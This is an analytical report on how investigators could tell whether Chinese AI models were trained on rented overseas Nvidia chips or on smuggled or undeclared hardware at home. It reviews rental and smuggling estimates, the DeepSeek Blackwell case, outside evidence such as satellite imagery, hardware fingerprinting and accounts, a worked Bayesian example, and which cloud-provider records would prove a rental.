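Zakaria assigned a range of possible sizes to each known or suspected project, including ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba projects in Southeast Asia. He then repeatedly drew random values from those ranges and took the median total. The largest source of uncertainty was a ByteDance cluster at an Oracle site in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore.

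King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, estimates that Chinese companies could be renting at most 9 million H100-equivalents, which would require them to rent every chip on the market. The estimate starts with the about 20 million H100-equivalents sold from 2022 to 2025. Removing sales to China and to companies that don't rent out chips leaves about 16 million. Removing the computing reserved for the leading American AI labs leaves about 11 million, and further adjustments bring the total to 9 million. King thinks the true figure is probably near the bottom of the range, if the press reports are accurate.

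Nvidia has reportedly told data center customers not to sell more than 49% of their capacity to Chinese companies. If every provider complied, King's maximum of 9 million would fall to about 4.4 million.

According to ServerNews, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, expected the total to reach 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The institute was still urging the US government to restrict foreign cloud access, so its forecast probably doesn't account for the November rule.

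Using Epoch AI's data on individual sites, ChinaTalk's newer estimate is that sites in Johor and on the Indonesian island of Batam with probable Chinese tenants added about 700,000 H100-equivalents between January and October 2026. Three Johor sites hold about 94% of the overseas computing capacity that Epoch AI links to Chinese tenants. DayOne, a data center company, runs two of them and gets 69% of its revenue from a customer with "a leading short-form video platform". ChinaTalk reasonably guesses that this customer is ByteDance. A short-video company also needs accelerators to recommend videos, so some of this capacity may not be used to train language models.

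The estimates share evidence, so their agreement on about a million is weaker confirmation than agreement between independent estimates would be. King and Zakaria both rely on press reports of particular deals, and neither could see a cloud provider's customer records. The named deals in the conversion table, which are the INF Tech, Tencent–Datasection and ByteDance clusters, add up to about 150,000 H100-equivalents. That is an eighth of ChinaTalk's November figure, and most of those chips were only planned or under consideration when the reports came out. Most of the estimate therefore depends on identifying the tenants of a few large sites.

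ChinaTalk's two estimates differ on whether the chips are useful for large-scale training. In April, Zakaria doubted that they were because of latency, the delay in sending data between China and the data centers. In November, ChinaTalk counted rented clusters as a third of the computing China could use to train its most advanced models. The November position is more convincing because chips mainly exchange data with others in the same cluster during training, so their distance from China matters little once the training data has arrived.

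At 40% utilization, 1.2 million H100s could supply 3.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days. The 9,500 H100s missing in the earlier example are less than 1% of that number. Rented computing could therefore fill the gap many times over, but the national total isn't enough to establish whether a particular developer had access to it.

### Connecting a rental to a model

The Financial Times article about Alibaba and ByteDance comes closest to connecting rentals with models, but it doesn't specify which versions of Alibaba's Qwen or ByteDance's Doubao the companies trained in Southeast Asia, or for how long.

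Will DePue, who used to work at OpenAI, analyzed top Chinese models and found signs of training on Blackwell chips in six of them, made by four different labs. According to ChinaTalk, the labs could only have rented or smuggled these chips. If DePue is right, the models used chips that are missing from any list of China's legal purchases, but his analysis doesn't show whether the chips were in China or abroad.

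The effects of the November rule provide some indirect evidence that Chinese labs relied on rented chips. Bloomberg found that data centers in the region now have spare capacity. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cites a Reuters report that Zhipu AI, which makes the GLM models, has postponed releases because it has less access to advanced accelerators. Zhipu may have needed rented chips for serving users as well as for training.

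To work out how much of a mismatch a rental explains, a verifier needs to know which model the developer trained, on which cluster and for how many chip-days. Public reports show that large rentals exist, but none gives all three details.

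## How likely is undeclared hardware inside China instead?

China almost certainly has hundreds of thousands of accelerators that no official list would show. Epoch AI's median estimate is 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents, which would be roughly a third of the country's AI computing power at the end of 2025. It is much harder to show that a particular developer used such chips for a particular model.

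Buying and selling restricted Nvidia chips is legal inside China, as *China acquired recently banned Nvidia chips in Super Micro and Dell servers*, a 2024 Reuters report in The Straits Times, explains. Beijing could therefore declare smuggled chips without admitting an offense under Chinese law. The chips' owners have more to fear from US authorities, because a declared serial number would help investigators trace the original sale. Many Chinese technology companies already avoid holding Nvidia hardware on their own books for fear of US sanctions, according to industry sources cited in *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at US$1 million in China*, an April 2026 Reuters report in The Standard. A verifier who audited only the developer could therefore miss chips that belong, on paper, to an obscure supplier.

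### Where undeclared chips could come from

A declaration could also omit legal chips. Epoch AI's figures imply that China had legally imported or made roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025.

Some of these are Nvidia chips from before the US bans of October 2022 and October 2023 that are still useful for training. Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs* (2025) describes the cluster behind DeepSeek's R1 model as 50,000 Hopper chips, including 10,000 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia sold in China until the 2023 ban. Chips from before the bans are also hard to distinguish from smuggled ones. When Reuters found ten Chinese institutions buying restricted chips in late 2023 and early 2024, it could not determine whether the sellers had acquired them before the ban.

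China also imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s legally, before the US restricted them in April 2025. Epoch AI counts these as about 220,000 H100-equivalents. An H100 is up to 6.7 times as fast as an H20, so that is about 1.5 million physical chips. Replacing one H100 with nearly seven H20s takes more servers and network links, which makes the H20 a poor choice for a large training run.

The H200 is much better for training. The Institute for Progress (IFP) argues that Chinese labs could use Hopper chips to build training clusters as capable as American ones at 50% extra cost. The US began allowing H200 exports case by case in January 2026, but none had shipped by April. It has since approved about two dozen Chinese firms to buy or handle them, according to a New York Times report summarized in Attack of the Fanboy's *Chinese university with military ties buys Nvidia chips despite trade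 ban*. It is unclear how many chips those firms have received.

Chinese-made accelerators never cross a border, so no foreign exporter or customs office has a record of them. Huawei reportedly aimed to make 400,000 of its Ascend 910 chips in 2025. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* calculates that the Chinese manufacturer SMIC could make tens of millions of Ascend dies (the bare pieces of silicon) a year if it used all its advanced capacity for them. But a finished accelerator needs fast memory, and Huawei has trouble getting enough. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts Huawei's 2026 output at under 4% of Nvidia's, measured in computing power, and says the share could be around 1% by 2028 without foreign memory.

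Developers have also struggled to train large models on these chips. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* attributed this to frequent defects and a small supply split among many companies. Some developers now succeed. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, says it trained its LongCat-2.0 model entirely on specialized AI chips, and Will DePue found no trace of Nvidia hardware in the weights, according to Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*.

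Finally, developers can use workstation and gaming cards for AI. In *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, Downing (2026) describes cards that comply with US rules as one of China's two routes to Nvidia computing, and says they are running short. In *Nvidia's banned AI servers are selling for $1.1 million*, Thubron reports that the price of one workstation card, the RTX 6000 Pro, rose from around 50,000 yuan at the start of 2026 to as much as 130,000. The increase is evidence of demand, but it doesn't show how many cards are in use. Workstation and gaming cards lack the fast direct links between chips in a data center server, so they suit inference and small fine-tuning jobs better than large training runs.

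### How strong is the evidence of smuggling?

Few of the known cases have ended in an admission of guilt. One that did involved a company called Hao Global, and the plea deal covers 1,776 H100s that reportedly reached China.

In the largest case, which is still unproven, US prosecutors in March 2026 charged Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, and two others with conspiring to divert servers to China. Prosecutors say a Southeast Asian company bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025 and that a substantial portion went on to China, according to a Reuters report in the Hindustan Times. The indictment specifically alleges that $510 million worth arrived, Epoch AI notes, but also that the buyer had no room for most of its servers and sent them on through brokers. Epoch AI counts the whole $2.5 billion as about 80,000 chips, or 141,000 H100-equivalents.

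The best evidence that restricted chips are physically in China comes from loan documents for equipment in a Shanghai data center. *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*, a November 2026 Bloomberg report carried by The Straits Times, describes the documents and links the data center to the founder of Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company under US investigation. One firm pledged a GB300 rack, which holds 72 Blackwell chips, and gave its serial number. Bloomberg entered the number in a public warranty database and found a matching model made by Gigabyte, a Taiwanese company. Another firm listed a GB200 server and 32 servers with H200s. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had claimed that Blackwell systems were too big to smuggle. Bloomberg could not establish how the rack got to Shanghai and has no evidence that Megaspeed, which denies diverting chips, sent it there.

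These documents cover only a few hundred chips, and most procurement records cover even fewer. In October 2026 Northwestern Polytechnical University, which has close ties to the Chinese military, bought two H200s from a domestic supplier for 874,700 yuan. Reuters found the purchase on the university's website (*PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show*, The Straits Times). The university is on a US blacklist, so it normally couldn't get a license. But the chips could have entered China under another buyer's license, so the record doesn't prove that anyone smuggled them. C4ADS (2026), a research group that studies illicit trade, found at least 56 restricted chips in university and research purchases over about six months.

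The university also signed five contracts with Chinese companies to rent access to restricted Nvidia chips. An invoice for rented compute therefore doesn't show that the chips were abroad.

The China Telecom case is weaker. Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network* reports that in October 2026 the Israeli security firm Lava identified 32 B300s in the company's network. Lava found them through Nvidia monitoring software that was visible from outside, but could not determine where the chips were. A company's network can extend beyond its home country, so this is better evidence of who was using the chips than of their location.

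Nvidia did not deny the finding. It called smuggling "a drop in the bucket" and said that recent court cases involved less than 0.5% of controlled US products. But court cases cover only the smuggling that investigators found, and even a small share of worldwide sales could be a large share of China's supply.

Trade statistics suggest a bigger flow. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI says the gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Some shipments may have been falsely labeled. The Straits Times describes an $11 million delivery from Malaysia to Shanghai marked "storage chassis" at $264,108 each, which is far too much for a storage chassis but about the price of a Hopper server.

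### How many chips did smugglers bring in?

Later estimates build on one from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) estimates that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. CNAS simulated two smuggling routes. In one, shell companies buy small lots from resellers. In the other, front companies set up as cloud providers buy large volumes and re-export part of them. Separately, CNAS found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese marketplaces. The stated stock implied about 100,000 H100s, though CNAS considers these data patchy and probably unreliable.

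Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers have brought about 530,000 H100-equivalents into China. The estimate starts from almost 300,000 that prosecutors or journalists say smugglers diverted, or that went missing abroad. Epoch AI lowered that number to allow for false allegations and chips that never reached China, then raised it to account for undetected smuggling.

Estimates of the total smuggled into China depend heavily on the assumed detection rate. Epoch AI used a median of about 25%, partly because researchers have found similar rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. If 150,000 H100-equivalents from the known cases reached China, the total would be 600,000 at a 25% detection rate, 1.5 million at 10%, and under 190,000 at 80%.

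For the other count, Epoch AI multiplied the number of Chinese vendors by what each might sell in a year and added an allowance for chips that bypass those vendors. That gave a median of about 700,000. Combining the two counts gave 660,000, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Aqib Zakaria's earlier estimate was 452,000. Much of the difference arises because Epoch AI assumes that a larger share of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells. The estimates are not fully independent, because Zakaria started from the CNAS figure for 2024 and Epoch AI's vendor count uses the CNAS method.

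A single developer could not easily assemble a training cluster from smuggled chips. Many vendors sell dozens of chips a month. Others described orders of 200 or 300, and Epoch AI's database includes brokers who handled 2,400 and 4,800. Filling the gap of 9,500 H100s in the opening example would take about 3,800 B200s. Smugglers could plausibly supply that many, but the developer would need a large broker or several coordinated orders.

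### Did DeepSeek train on smuggled Blackwells?

In late 2025 The Information reported that DeepSeek was using several thousand smuggled Blackwell chips to train its next model. According to PhoneArena's *Is China's DeepSeek using smuggled GPUs to train its next-gen AI model?* (2025), "phantom" data centers in Southeast Asia bought the chips legally, and smugglers then took the equipment apart and shipped it to China disguised as other goods. PhoneArena gives a total of 2,000 to 2,300 chips. That is close to the size of INF Tech's cluster in Indonesia, so PhoneArena may have mixed up two stories.

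Nvidia said it had seen no evidence of phantom data centers and called such smuggling far-fetched, but promised to pursue any tip. DeepSeek reportedly denied using Blackwells and said it was training the model on H800s and Huawei's Ascend 910C.

A senior Trump administration official repeated the allegation in February 2026 and said the Blackwells were probably in DeepSeek's data center in Inner Mongolia. The official would not say how the government knew this or how DeepSeek got the chips, according to The Straits Times' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban*, a Reuters report. Nvidia declined to comment, and DeepSeek did not respond.

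Technical evidence now supports the claim that DeepSeek used Blackwells. DePue found that the weights of both V4 models DeepSeek released in April 2026 match Blackwell hardware, and he confirmed the match for the smaller one, V4-Flash, on physical chips. This makes DeepSeek's reported denial hard to believe. However, the traces only identify the hardware that created a model's initial weights. Unemployment Labs considers it likely but unproven that DeepSeek also trained the models on Blackwells.

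There is much less evidence for Inner Mongolia. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that DeepSeek trained in China. If that was true of V4, the chips were probably smuggled, because no US licenses to export Blackwells to China have been reported. But DeepSeek could have rented chips abroad for V4. DePue estimates that the larger version, V4-Pro, needed 2,000 to 2,500 Blackwells for two to three months. That is about half as many chips as Tencent's Osaka cluster has, and a cluster that small could have been in China or abroad.

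### Chips that move after installation

The alleged route to DeepSeek combines both explanations, because the chips really are abroad at first and are later moved to China. Records from their time abroad can then hide their presence in China.

Suppose a Malaysian provider installs 9,500 H100s, shows them to an inspector and leases them to a Shanghai developer for 90 days. After 30 days the provider ships the chips to Shanghai, where the training run continues. The purchase invoice, the inspection report and the lease are all genuine. A verifier who relies on these documents will attribute 855,000 chip-days to Malaysia, although the chips supplied only 285,000 there. The residual will be zero, and the verifier will miss 9,500 chips inside China. If the lease continues on paper, the developer can use it to explain its next model too.

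It is not known how often this happens. Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, but Nvidia found servers equivalent to about 86,000 at its sites. Epoch AI considers it possible that none of the missing 50,000 went to China. GSMinfo's *У Китаї знайшли заборонені сервери NVIDIA Blackwell, попри експортні обмеження США* reports a Bloomberg source's claim that some of the restricted servers in Shanghai first went to Aperia Cloud Services, a Singapore company and official Nvidia cloud partner. That claim doesn't show who moved the servers, or that Aperia knew.

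An inspection shows only where the chips were that day. One smuggling broker told journalists that Nvidia staff had to visit the site to check the installation of his $120 million order. Epoch AI counts that order among its smuggling cases.

### Why smuggle chips when renting was legal?

According to Stanciuc (2026), in *The US is mapping how China rents the Nvidia chips*, smuggling can lead to prosecution, while renting in Thailand or Malaysia was legal at the time. Renting also avoids repair problems, since Nvidia provides no support for smuggled systems. If legal rental was cheap and plentiful, a developer had little reason to risk using smuggled chips.

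But smuggled servers were not always more expensive. The table below shows the price of an eight-chip server spread over three years of continuous use, excluding electricity, space, networking, repairs and resale value. For comparison, Datasection's July 2025 price for B200s was $3.09 per chip-hour.

| Date | Server | Price in China | US price | Hardware cost per chip-hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
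| July 2025 | B200 | $420,000–490,000 | About $300,000 | $2.00–2.33 |
| Late 2025 | B300 | About $570,000 | About $500,000 | $2.70 |
| April 2026 | B300 | About $1 million | About $550,000 | $4.80 |
| November 2026 | B300 | $3–3.4 million | $500,000–600,000 | $14–16 |

The July 2025 prices come from a Financial Times investigation summarized in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese companies allegedly smuggled in $1bn worth of Nvidia AI chips*. At those prices, smuggled chips could have been as cheap as rented ones for a company with its own data center. The argument that cheap rental made smuggling unnecessary is therefore weak for 2025. Epoch AI estimates that smuggling grew sharply that year.

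By November 2026 the hardware alone cost more than four times Datasection's price. Sellers in Shenzhen quoted these prices, $3 million and higher, to a Washington Post reporter, according to *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* from Tom's Hardware. Buyers willing to pay that much must want something that overseas rental doesn't offer. They may have data that cannot leave China, or worry that a foreign provider will cancel, as Oracle reportedly did with Tencent.

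However, high prices don't show that many chips are arriving. Reuters' sources attributed the April rise to a crackdown that had dried up supply after the Super Micro charges. The November figures are asking prices, so they may be higher than what most buyers pay.

For large models trained before November 2026, rental is usually a more likely explanation than undeclared hardware. Renting was legal, the estimated rented capacity was larger than the smuggled stock, and much of that capacity was in large clusters. DeepSeek is a possible exception because it reportedly trains in China.

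The November 2026 US restriction on rentals makes smuggling more likely for later models. The Hindustan Times reported that before the rule, Chinese companies were rushing to reserve overseas chips while traders in China stockpiled restricted ones. Developers that lose their rentals now have more reason to pay grey-market prices, and data centers in Southeast Asia have idle chips that smugglers could try to buy. Tougher enforcement could keep many of those chips out of China.

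The rule also makes an innocent explanation harder to prove. A developer that rented chips in Malaysia in 2025 could show the invoices without admitting to anything illegal. Once the restrictions apply, invoices for an unlicensed rental could expose the developer and its provider to penalties, so both would have a reason to hide them.

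## What can be learned without the cloud provider's records?

Without the cloud provider's records, an investigator can often show that a developer had access to rented or smuggled chips, but can rarely show which of them trained a particular model. Evidence helps only if it is more likely under one explanation than under the other. A busy data center in Malaysia would exist whether or not the developer trained its model there, so a photograph of the building hardly helps.

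The table compares the main kinds of outside evidence.

| Evidence | If the developer rented abroad | If it used undeclared chips at home | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model and technical report | Traces of a chip type available for rent; the report may name it | Possibly the same traces; the report names legal chips or none | The same chip types are on both sides of the border |
| Satellite images and power use | A foreign site that was running at the time | An undeclared site, or extra chips in a declared one | Small sites look ordinary, and images don't show the tenant |
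| Chip sales and customs data | Chips sold to a foreign provider and still there | A foreign sale and a re-export, or a domestic sale missing from the declaration | The first sale can look identical in both cases |
| Movement of data and weights | Data goes out and finished weights come back | Weights first appear in China | Companies move large files for many reasons |
| Company accounts | Payments to a foreign provider | Server purchases, or payments to a domestic supplier | Intermediaries hide the provider, and totals don't name a model |
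| Staff travel and testimony | Witnesses who used or ran the foreign cluster | Witnesses who installed the chips in China | Remote access needs no travel, and a witness may know only half the story |
| Secret intelligence | Officials say the developer trained abroad | Officials say it trained at home | Outsiders can't check the source |

### The model and its technical report

A technical report is the developer's own account of how it built a model. Until November 2026, a developer that legally rented chips could name them in its report, while one that used smuggled chips had good reason to name different hardware. A report that describes a rented cluster is therefore mild evidence of rental. It is harder to infer anything from a report that omits the hardware, because the developer may want to keep such details from competitors.

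The model can at best reveal the type of chip. An H100 does the same arithmetic in Shanghai as in Malaysia, so its location doesn't affect the weights. For example, Will DePue matched DeepSeek's V4 models to Blackwell hardware, but the match doesn't show whether DeepSeek rented the chips or used smuggled ones. A trace of Huawei's Ascend chips would point more strongly to China, since few of them are likely to be for rent elsewhere, but the developer might have declared those chips.

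The number format of the weights is a weaker clue. Blackwell chips can calculate directly in 4-bit floating point and Hopper chips can't, so weights in a 4-bit format made for Blackwell suggest that the developer had Blackwells in mind. But the developer could have trained the model in 8-bit or 16-bit arithmetic on older chips and converted the weights afterwards. If the technical report describes training in the 4-bit format, it's much more likely that the developer used Blackwells, but they could have been in its own country or overseas.

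Researchers have had more success identifying the chips that run a finished model. *Hardware and Software Platform Inference* (Zhang, Foerster and colleagues, 2024) presents two tests based on rounding. Chips and software differ in how they order and round their calculations, so the same model can produce slightly different outputs on different machines. For example, if a computer rounds to a whole number after every addition, adding 0.4 to 100.4 and then adding 0.5 gives 102, but adding 0.4 and 0.5 first and then adding the result to 100.4 gives 101.

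In the first test, the researchers crafted inputs that lie on the border between two answers. A small image model might label the same picture a frog on one setup and a plane on another. This method was unstable for language models, so the researchers instead prompted the model for random words, collected the scores it gave to candidate words, and trained a classifier to recognize patterns in the binary digits of those scores.

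The classifier worked well when the researchers knew the model and could run it on every candidate setup. It had to choose among 18 combinations of three Nvidia chips, two number formats and three software variants, and it was right 83.9% of the time, compared with 5.6% for guessing. In a test closer to a commercial service, with 16 combinations, its accuracy was 99.1%. It did much worse on language models it had not seen in training, even though it only had to distinguish four number formats. Its average accuracy there ranged from 22.7% to 60.3%, compared with 25% for guessing.

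Even a perfect version of the method would identify the hardware running the model, not the hardware that trained it. A developer can train on rented H100s in Malaysia and then serve users from Huawei chips in Shanghai. The method also failed to distinguish two older Nvidia cards with similar specifications, and the H100 and H800 might be hard to tell apart for the same reason. Zhang and colleagues tested no Blackwell or Ascend chips. A provider could also try to defeat the test by adding random noise to the model's outputs.

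Rounding differences can identify a chip model but not an individual chip, according to *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026). To recognize an individual chip, a verifier has to run a test on it. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (2026) describes such a test on 24 H200s rented from a cloud provider. Each run took about three seconds, and runs on the same chip generally resembled each other more than runs on different chips, with occasional outliers. A verifier could use the test to recognize a chip in Shanghai that it had tested in Malaysia, but would need access to the chip in both places.

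### Satellite images and electricity

Large data centers are fairly easy to recognize from above. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the combination of cooling equipment, backup generators and a substation distinguishes them from warehouses and factories. Epoch AI counts and measures the cooling units to estimate the computing equipment's power use, and from that the number of chips. It expects its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure 80% of the time. By November 2026 its database covered about 45% of the world's deployed AI computing, though the share could be as low as 30% or as high as 78%.

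Smaller sites are much harder to find. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) puts the limit of reliable satellite detection at about 10 megawatts (MW), or roughly 10,000 H100s, if nobody is trying to hide the site. A site that size needs cooling towers or large chillers that look out of place on a small building. At 1 MW, the chillers resemble those on a hospital or supermarket, and 100 H100s fit in a shipping container. The 10 MW limit comes from a single classifier, which found every data center above that size in its sample and missed all four below it.

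The 9,500 missing H100s in the opening example would draw about 10 MW, right at this limit. But 3,800 B200s could do the same work on a little under 6 MW, because a B200's rated power is only about 40% higher than an H100's. A developer could also put undeclared chips in a declared data center, leaving no new building to find.

China has many buildings that could hold hidden chips. The *China AI Infrastructure Surge Report* (2025), by the intelligence company Strider and the US think tank SCSP, cites a Chinese government-affiliated institute's count of more than 250 AI data centers built or announced by mid-2024. Finding another data center is therefore poor evidence that a developer trained a model on hidden chips.

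In Malaysia, the difficulty is identifying the tenant. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that a well-documented American site has 237 MW of computing power, but even there it marks the likely user, Google DeepMind, as "speculative".

Images are more useful for disproving a claim than for confirming one. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares announcements about a data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, with satellite images of the site. In April 2025 the builder, Khazna, said the steel structures were complete, but an image from less than three weeks earlier showed unfinished foundations. An investigator could test a rental claim the same way. If a developer says it trained a model at a Malaysian site in March, but images show that the site had no roof until June, the claim is false.

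Once construction is finished, ordinary images reveal little about whether the data center is running, but thermal images may be more useful. The Pulitzer Center reports that satellite images show a heat island around a data center in Pando, Uruguay, and SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* claims that the company's images can show when a site starts operating. SatVu sells these images, so its claim needs independent testing. Heat would show that the chips were busy, but not whose model they were training.

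Electricity records have similar limits. A steady 10 MW load could come from a data center, a cryptocurrency mine or a paper mill. The verifier would also need to get the records from a utility, and if the Chinese government were hiding chips, it would have no reason to let a utility share them. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* mentions espionage as another way to get grid data. Scher and colleagues expect governments to share electricity data more readily than other intelligence because it is less sensitive.

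If the foreign site is known, the verifier can use its electricity records to work out the most training that could have taken place there. Running 9,500 H100s for 90 days takes roughly 20 gigawatt-hours (GWh). If the Malaysian utility delivered only 12 GWh and the site generated no electricity of its own, H100s there could have done at most about 60% of the missing work. But Blackwells need about 40% less electricity for the same number of operations, so 12 GWh could be enough for all of it. The verifier therefore also has to know which chips the site held.

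### Sales records, customs data and accounts

Investigators can learn from sales records that chips are missing. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million AI chips in its data to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China in general and 3.36 million to a mix of small and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the remainder, leaving around a million chips unaccounted for. The gap in the example is about 1% of that million.

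Under the treaty Scher and colleagues drafted, national authorities would collect several years of sales records from chip makers and server companies, then compare them with declared clusters. If Huawei sold 10,000 chips to a Chinese developer and no declaration included them, the comparison would reveal the omission. This would work less well for smuggled Nvidia chips because, as with Megaspeed's purchases, the sales record looks the same wherever the chips end up.

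Customs data could show a later shipment to China only if someone labeled it honestly. The mismatch between Chinese and Malaysian trade figures can't identify the buyer, let alone the model.

A hidden data center also needs cooling, networking and electrical equipment. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests using documents from the suppliers of this equipment to find undeclared sites. This could work for a new building in China, but not if the developer added the chips to an existing data center with room to spare.

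Company accounts could also provide evidence of rented compute. At the August 2026 price of $2.80 per chip-hour, renting 9,500 H100s for 90 days would cost about $57 million. That would stand out in a start-up's accounts but could be hard to notice in Alibaba's or Tencent's much larger spending.

If the developer bought smuggled servers, its accounts might show a large purchase of equipment. But if a domestic supplier kept the servers on its own books, the developer would record a fee for computing services, just as it would for a rental abroad. The auditor then has to find out where the supplier's chips were. A payment to a Malaysian provider is only moderate evidence, because the developer may have been paying to serve overseas users. Accounts also usually cover a quarter or a year and don't divide computing costs by model.

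### Data, weights and staff

To train abroad, a developer usually has to send its training data out and bring the finished weights back. At four bytes per token, the 40 trillion tokens in the example take up about 160 terabytes. That fits on eight 20-terabyte hard drives, and Chinese engineers have reportedly carried data to Malaysia on drives. A 10-gigabit-per-second connection could transfer the data in about a day and a half. The weights of a trillion-parameter model, stored at 16 bits each, take up only 2 terabytes and would transfer over the same connection in less than half an hour.

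If a network operator or intelligence agency saw 160 terabytes go from the developer to a Malaysian cluster just before training began, that would be fairly good evidence of rental. But encryption can hide what the files contain, and a company with overseas users may send large files abroad every day. A developer that trains a model domestically may also send the weights abroad to serve it from foreign data centers, so investigators would need to establish which copy existed first.

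A lack of traffic is poor evidence of domestic training, because the data may have traveled by plane, or a foreign subsidiary may have collected it outside China.

Staff travel is also weak evidence, because engineers in Beijing can run a training job remotely and a trip to Malaysia could be for a sales meeting. Testimony could be much more useful than travel records or satellite images. A technician who installed servers in Shanghai knows where they were, and an engineer who managed the training run should know which cluster it used.

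However, the best witnesses have a lot to lose by talking. They may also know about only one source of chips. For example, an engineer who used the Malaysian cluster might never have heard of a second cluster in China. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that smaller facilities have fewer potential witnesses because they employ fewer people.

### Intelligence that governments won't publish

Governments can intercept messages and recruit informants, so officials may know far more than the public. Koopmanschap and Barten say it is hard to estimate from public information what agencies could find by combining all their methods. But outsiders can't tell whether the US official's claim about DeepSeek's Blackwells in Inner Mongolia came from an intercepted invoice or an analyst's inference, and they can't tell what kind of evidence is behind the White House's claim about Kimi K3 either.

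Such claims deserve some weight because officials may have excellent sources and good reasons to protect them. But an administration may want support for tighter export controls, and an official could sincerely repeat a mistaken assessment. Three officials who make the same claim may all have read the same report.

Naming a location makes a claim easier to test. Good Authority's *Commercial satellites, not U.S. intelligence, revealed China's missile program* describes how commercial images let private organizations, rather than Washington or Beijing, decide when to disclose information about China's nuclear program. An outside analyst could similarly check whether a data center exists where an official says it does and how much cooling it has, but could not see the chips inside.

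### Combining the evidence

Bayes' rule shows how much a piece of evidence should change someone's mind:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if rental ÷ chance of the evidence if undeclared domestic chips)

Suppose an investigator starts with odds of 3 to 1, or a probability of 75%, that a developer trained its model on rented overseas chips. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) A technician in Malaysia then testifies that the developer was running jobs on the site's chips during the training period. The investigator puts the chance of getting such testimony at 60% if the developer trained the model there and 10% if it trained on hidden chips at home, since it could still have rented the Malaysian chips for something else. The testimony is six times as likely under the rental explanation, so the odds rise to 18 to 1, or about 95%.

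Suppose the only evidence had been a trace of Blackwell chips in the model. If the chance of finding such a trace were 55% under rental and 50% under undeclared hardware, the odds of rental would rise from 3:1 to 3.3:1, and its probability from 75% to 77%.

An investigator can multiply the effects of several pieces of evidence only if they are independent under each explanation. If two newspapers quote the same technician, counting the testimony twice would raise the odds from 18:1 to 108:1, even though the second report adds no new information.

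The calculation also assumes that the developer used either rented chips or undeclared domestic ones. If it could have used both, the investigator needs to include a mixture as a third possibility. The next table keeps the starting odds between the first two explanations at 3 to 1 but gives a mixture a 20% chance. The technician's testimony is as likely under a mixture as under rental alone.

| Explanation | Before the testimony | Chance of the testimony | After the testimony |
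|---|---|---|---|
| Rental only | 60% | 60% | 72% |
| Undeclared domestic chips only | 20% | 10% | 4% |
| Both | 20% | 60% | 24% |

Rental alone is still 18 times as likely as undeclared chips alone. But there is a 28% chance that undeclared chips contributed, compared with about 5% in the simpler calculation. The testimony made a mixture of rental and undeclared chips slightly more likely. If an error in the compute estimate could also explain the gap, the table would need a fourth row.

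More witnesses to the rental wouldn't help the investigator choose between rental alone and a mixture, because they would give the same testimony in either case. To rule out a mixture, the investigator needs to know whether the rental supplied enough chip-days to explain the entire mismatch.

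## Which cloud records would settle the question?

The cloud provider's records can show how many chip-days a rental supplied and what the developer did with them. A rental explains a model only if seven things are true:

1. The chips existed.
2. They stood at the named foreign site.
3. The provider assigned them to this developer.
4. The developer had them during the training period.
5. It used them for training and not for serving users.
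6. They supplied enough chip-days to fill the gap.
7. The training produced this model and not some other one.

If a developer rented 10,000 H100s in Malaysia and ran a chatbot on them the whole time, the rental was real but explains nothing.

The table shows how far each record would prove each point if the record were genuine and complete. "Partly" means the record supports the point but cannot confirm it without another record.

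| Record | Existed | At the site | This developer | Right dates | Training | Enough | This model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract and order form | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | No |
| Customer's identity and ultimate owner | No | No | Partly | No | No | No | No |
| Invoices, payments and metered chip-hours | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | No | Partly | No |
| Hardware register and import papers | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | No | Partly | No |
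| Logs assigning machines to customers | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | No | Partly | No |
| Job-scheduler logs | Partly | No | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Utilization, power and network telemetry | Partly | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Transfers of data and checkpoints | No | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | No | Partly |
| Checkpoint fingerprints | No | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |

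No row has "Yes" in every column, so the verifier has to combine records, which works only if they share identifiers. The contract leads to a billing account, the account to particular rented machines, the machines to serial numbers, and the serial numbers to a building. A machine's name in the job log also leads to a training run and to the folder where the run saved the model. If one of these links is missing, the verifier may be able to prove that a rental and a training run both took place, but not that the run used the rented machines.

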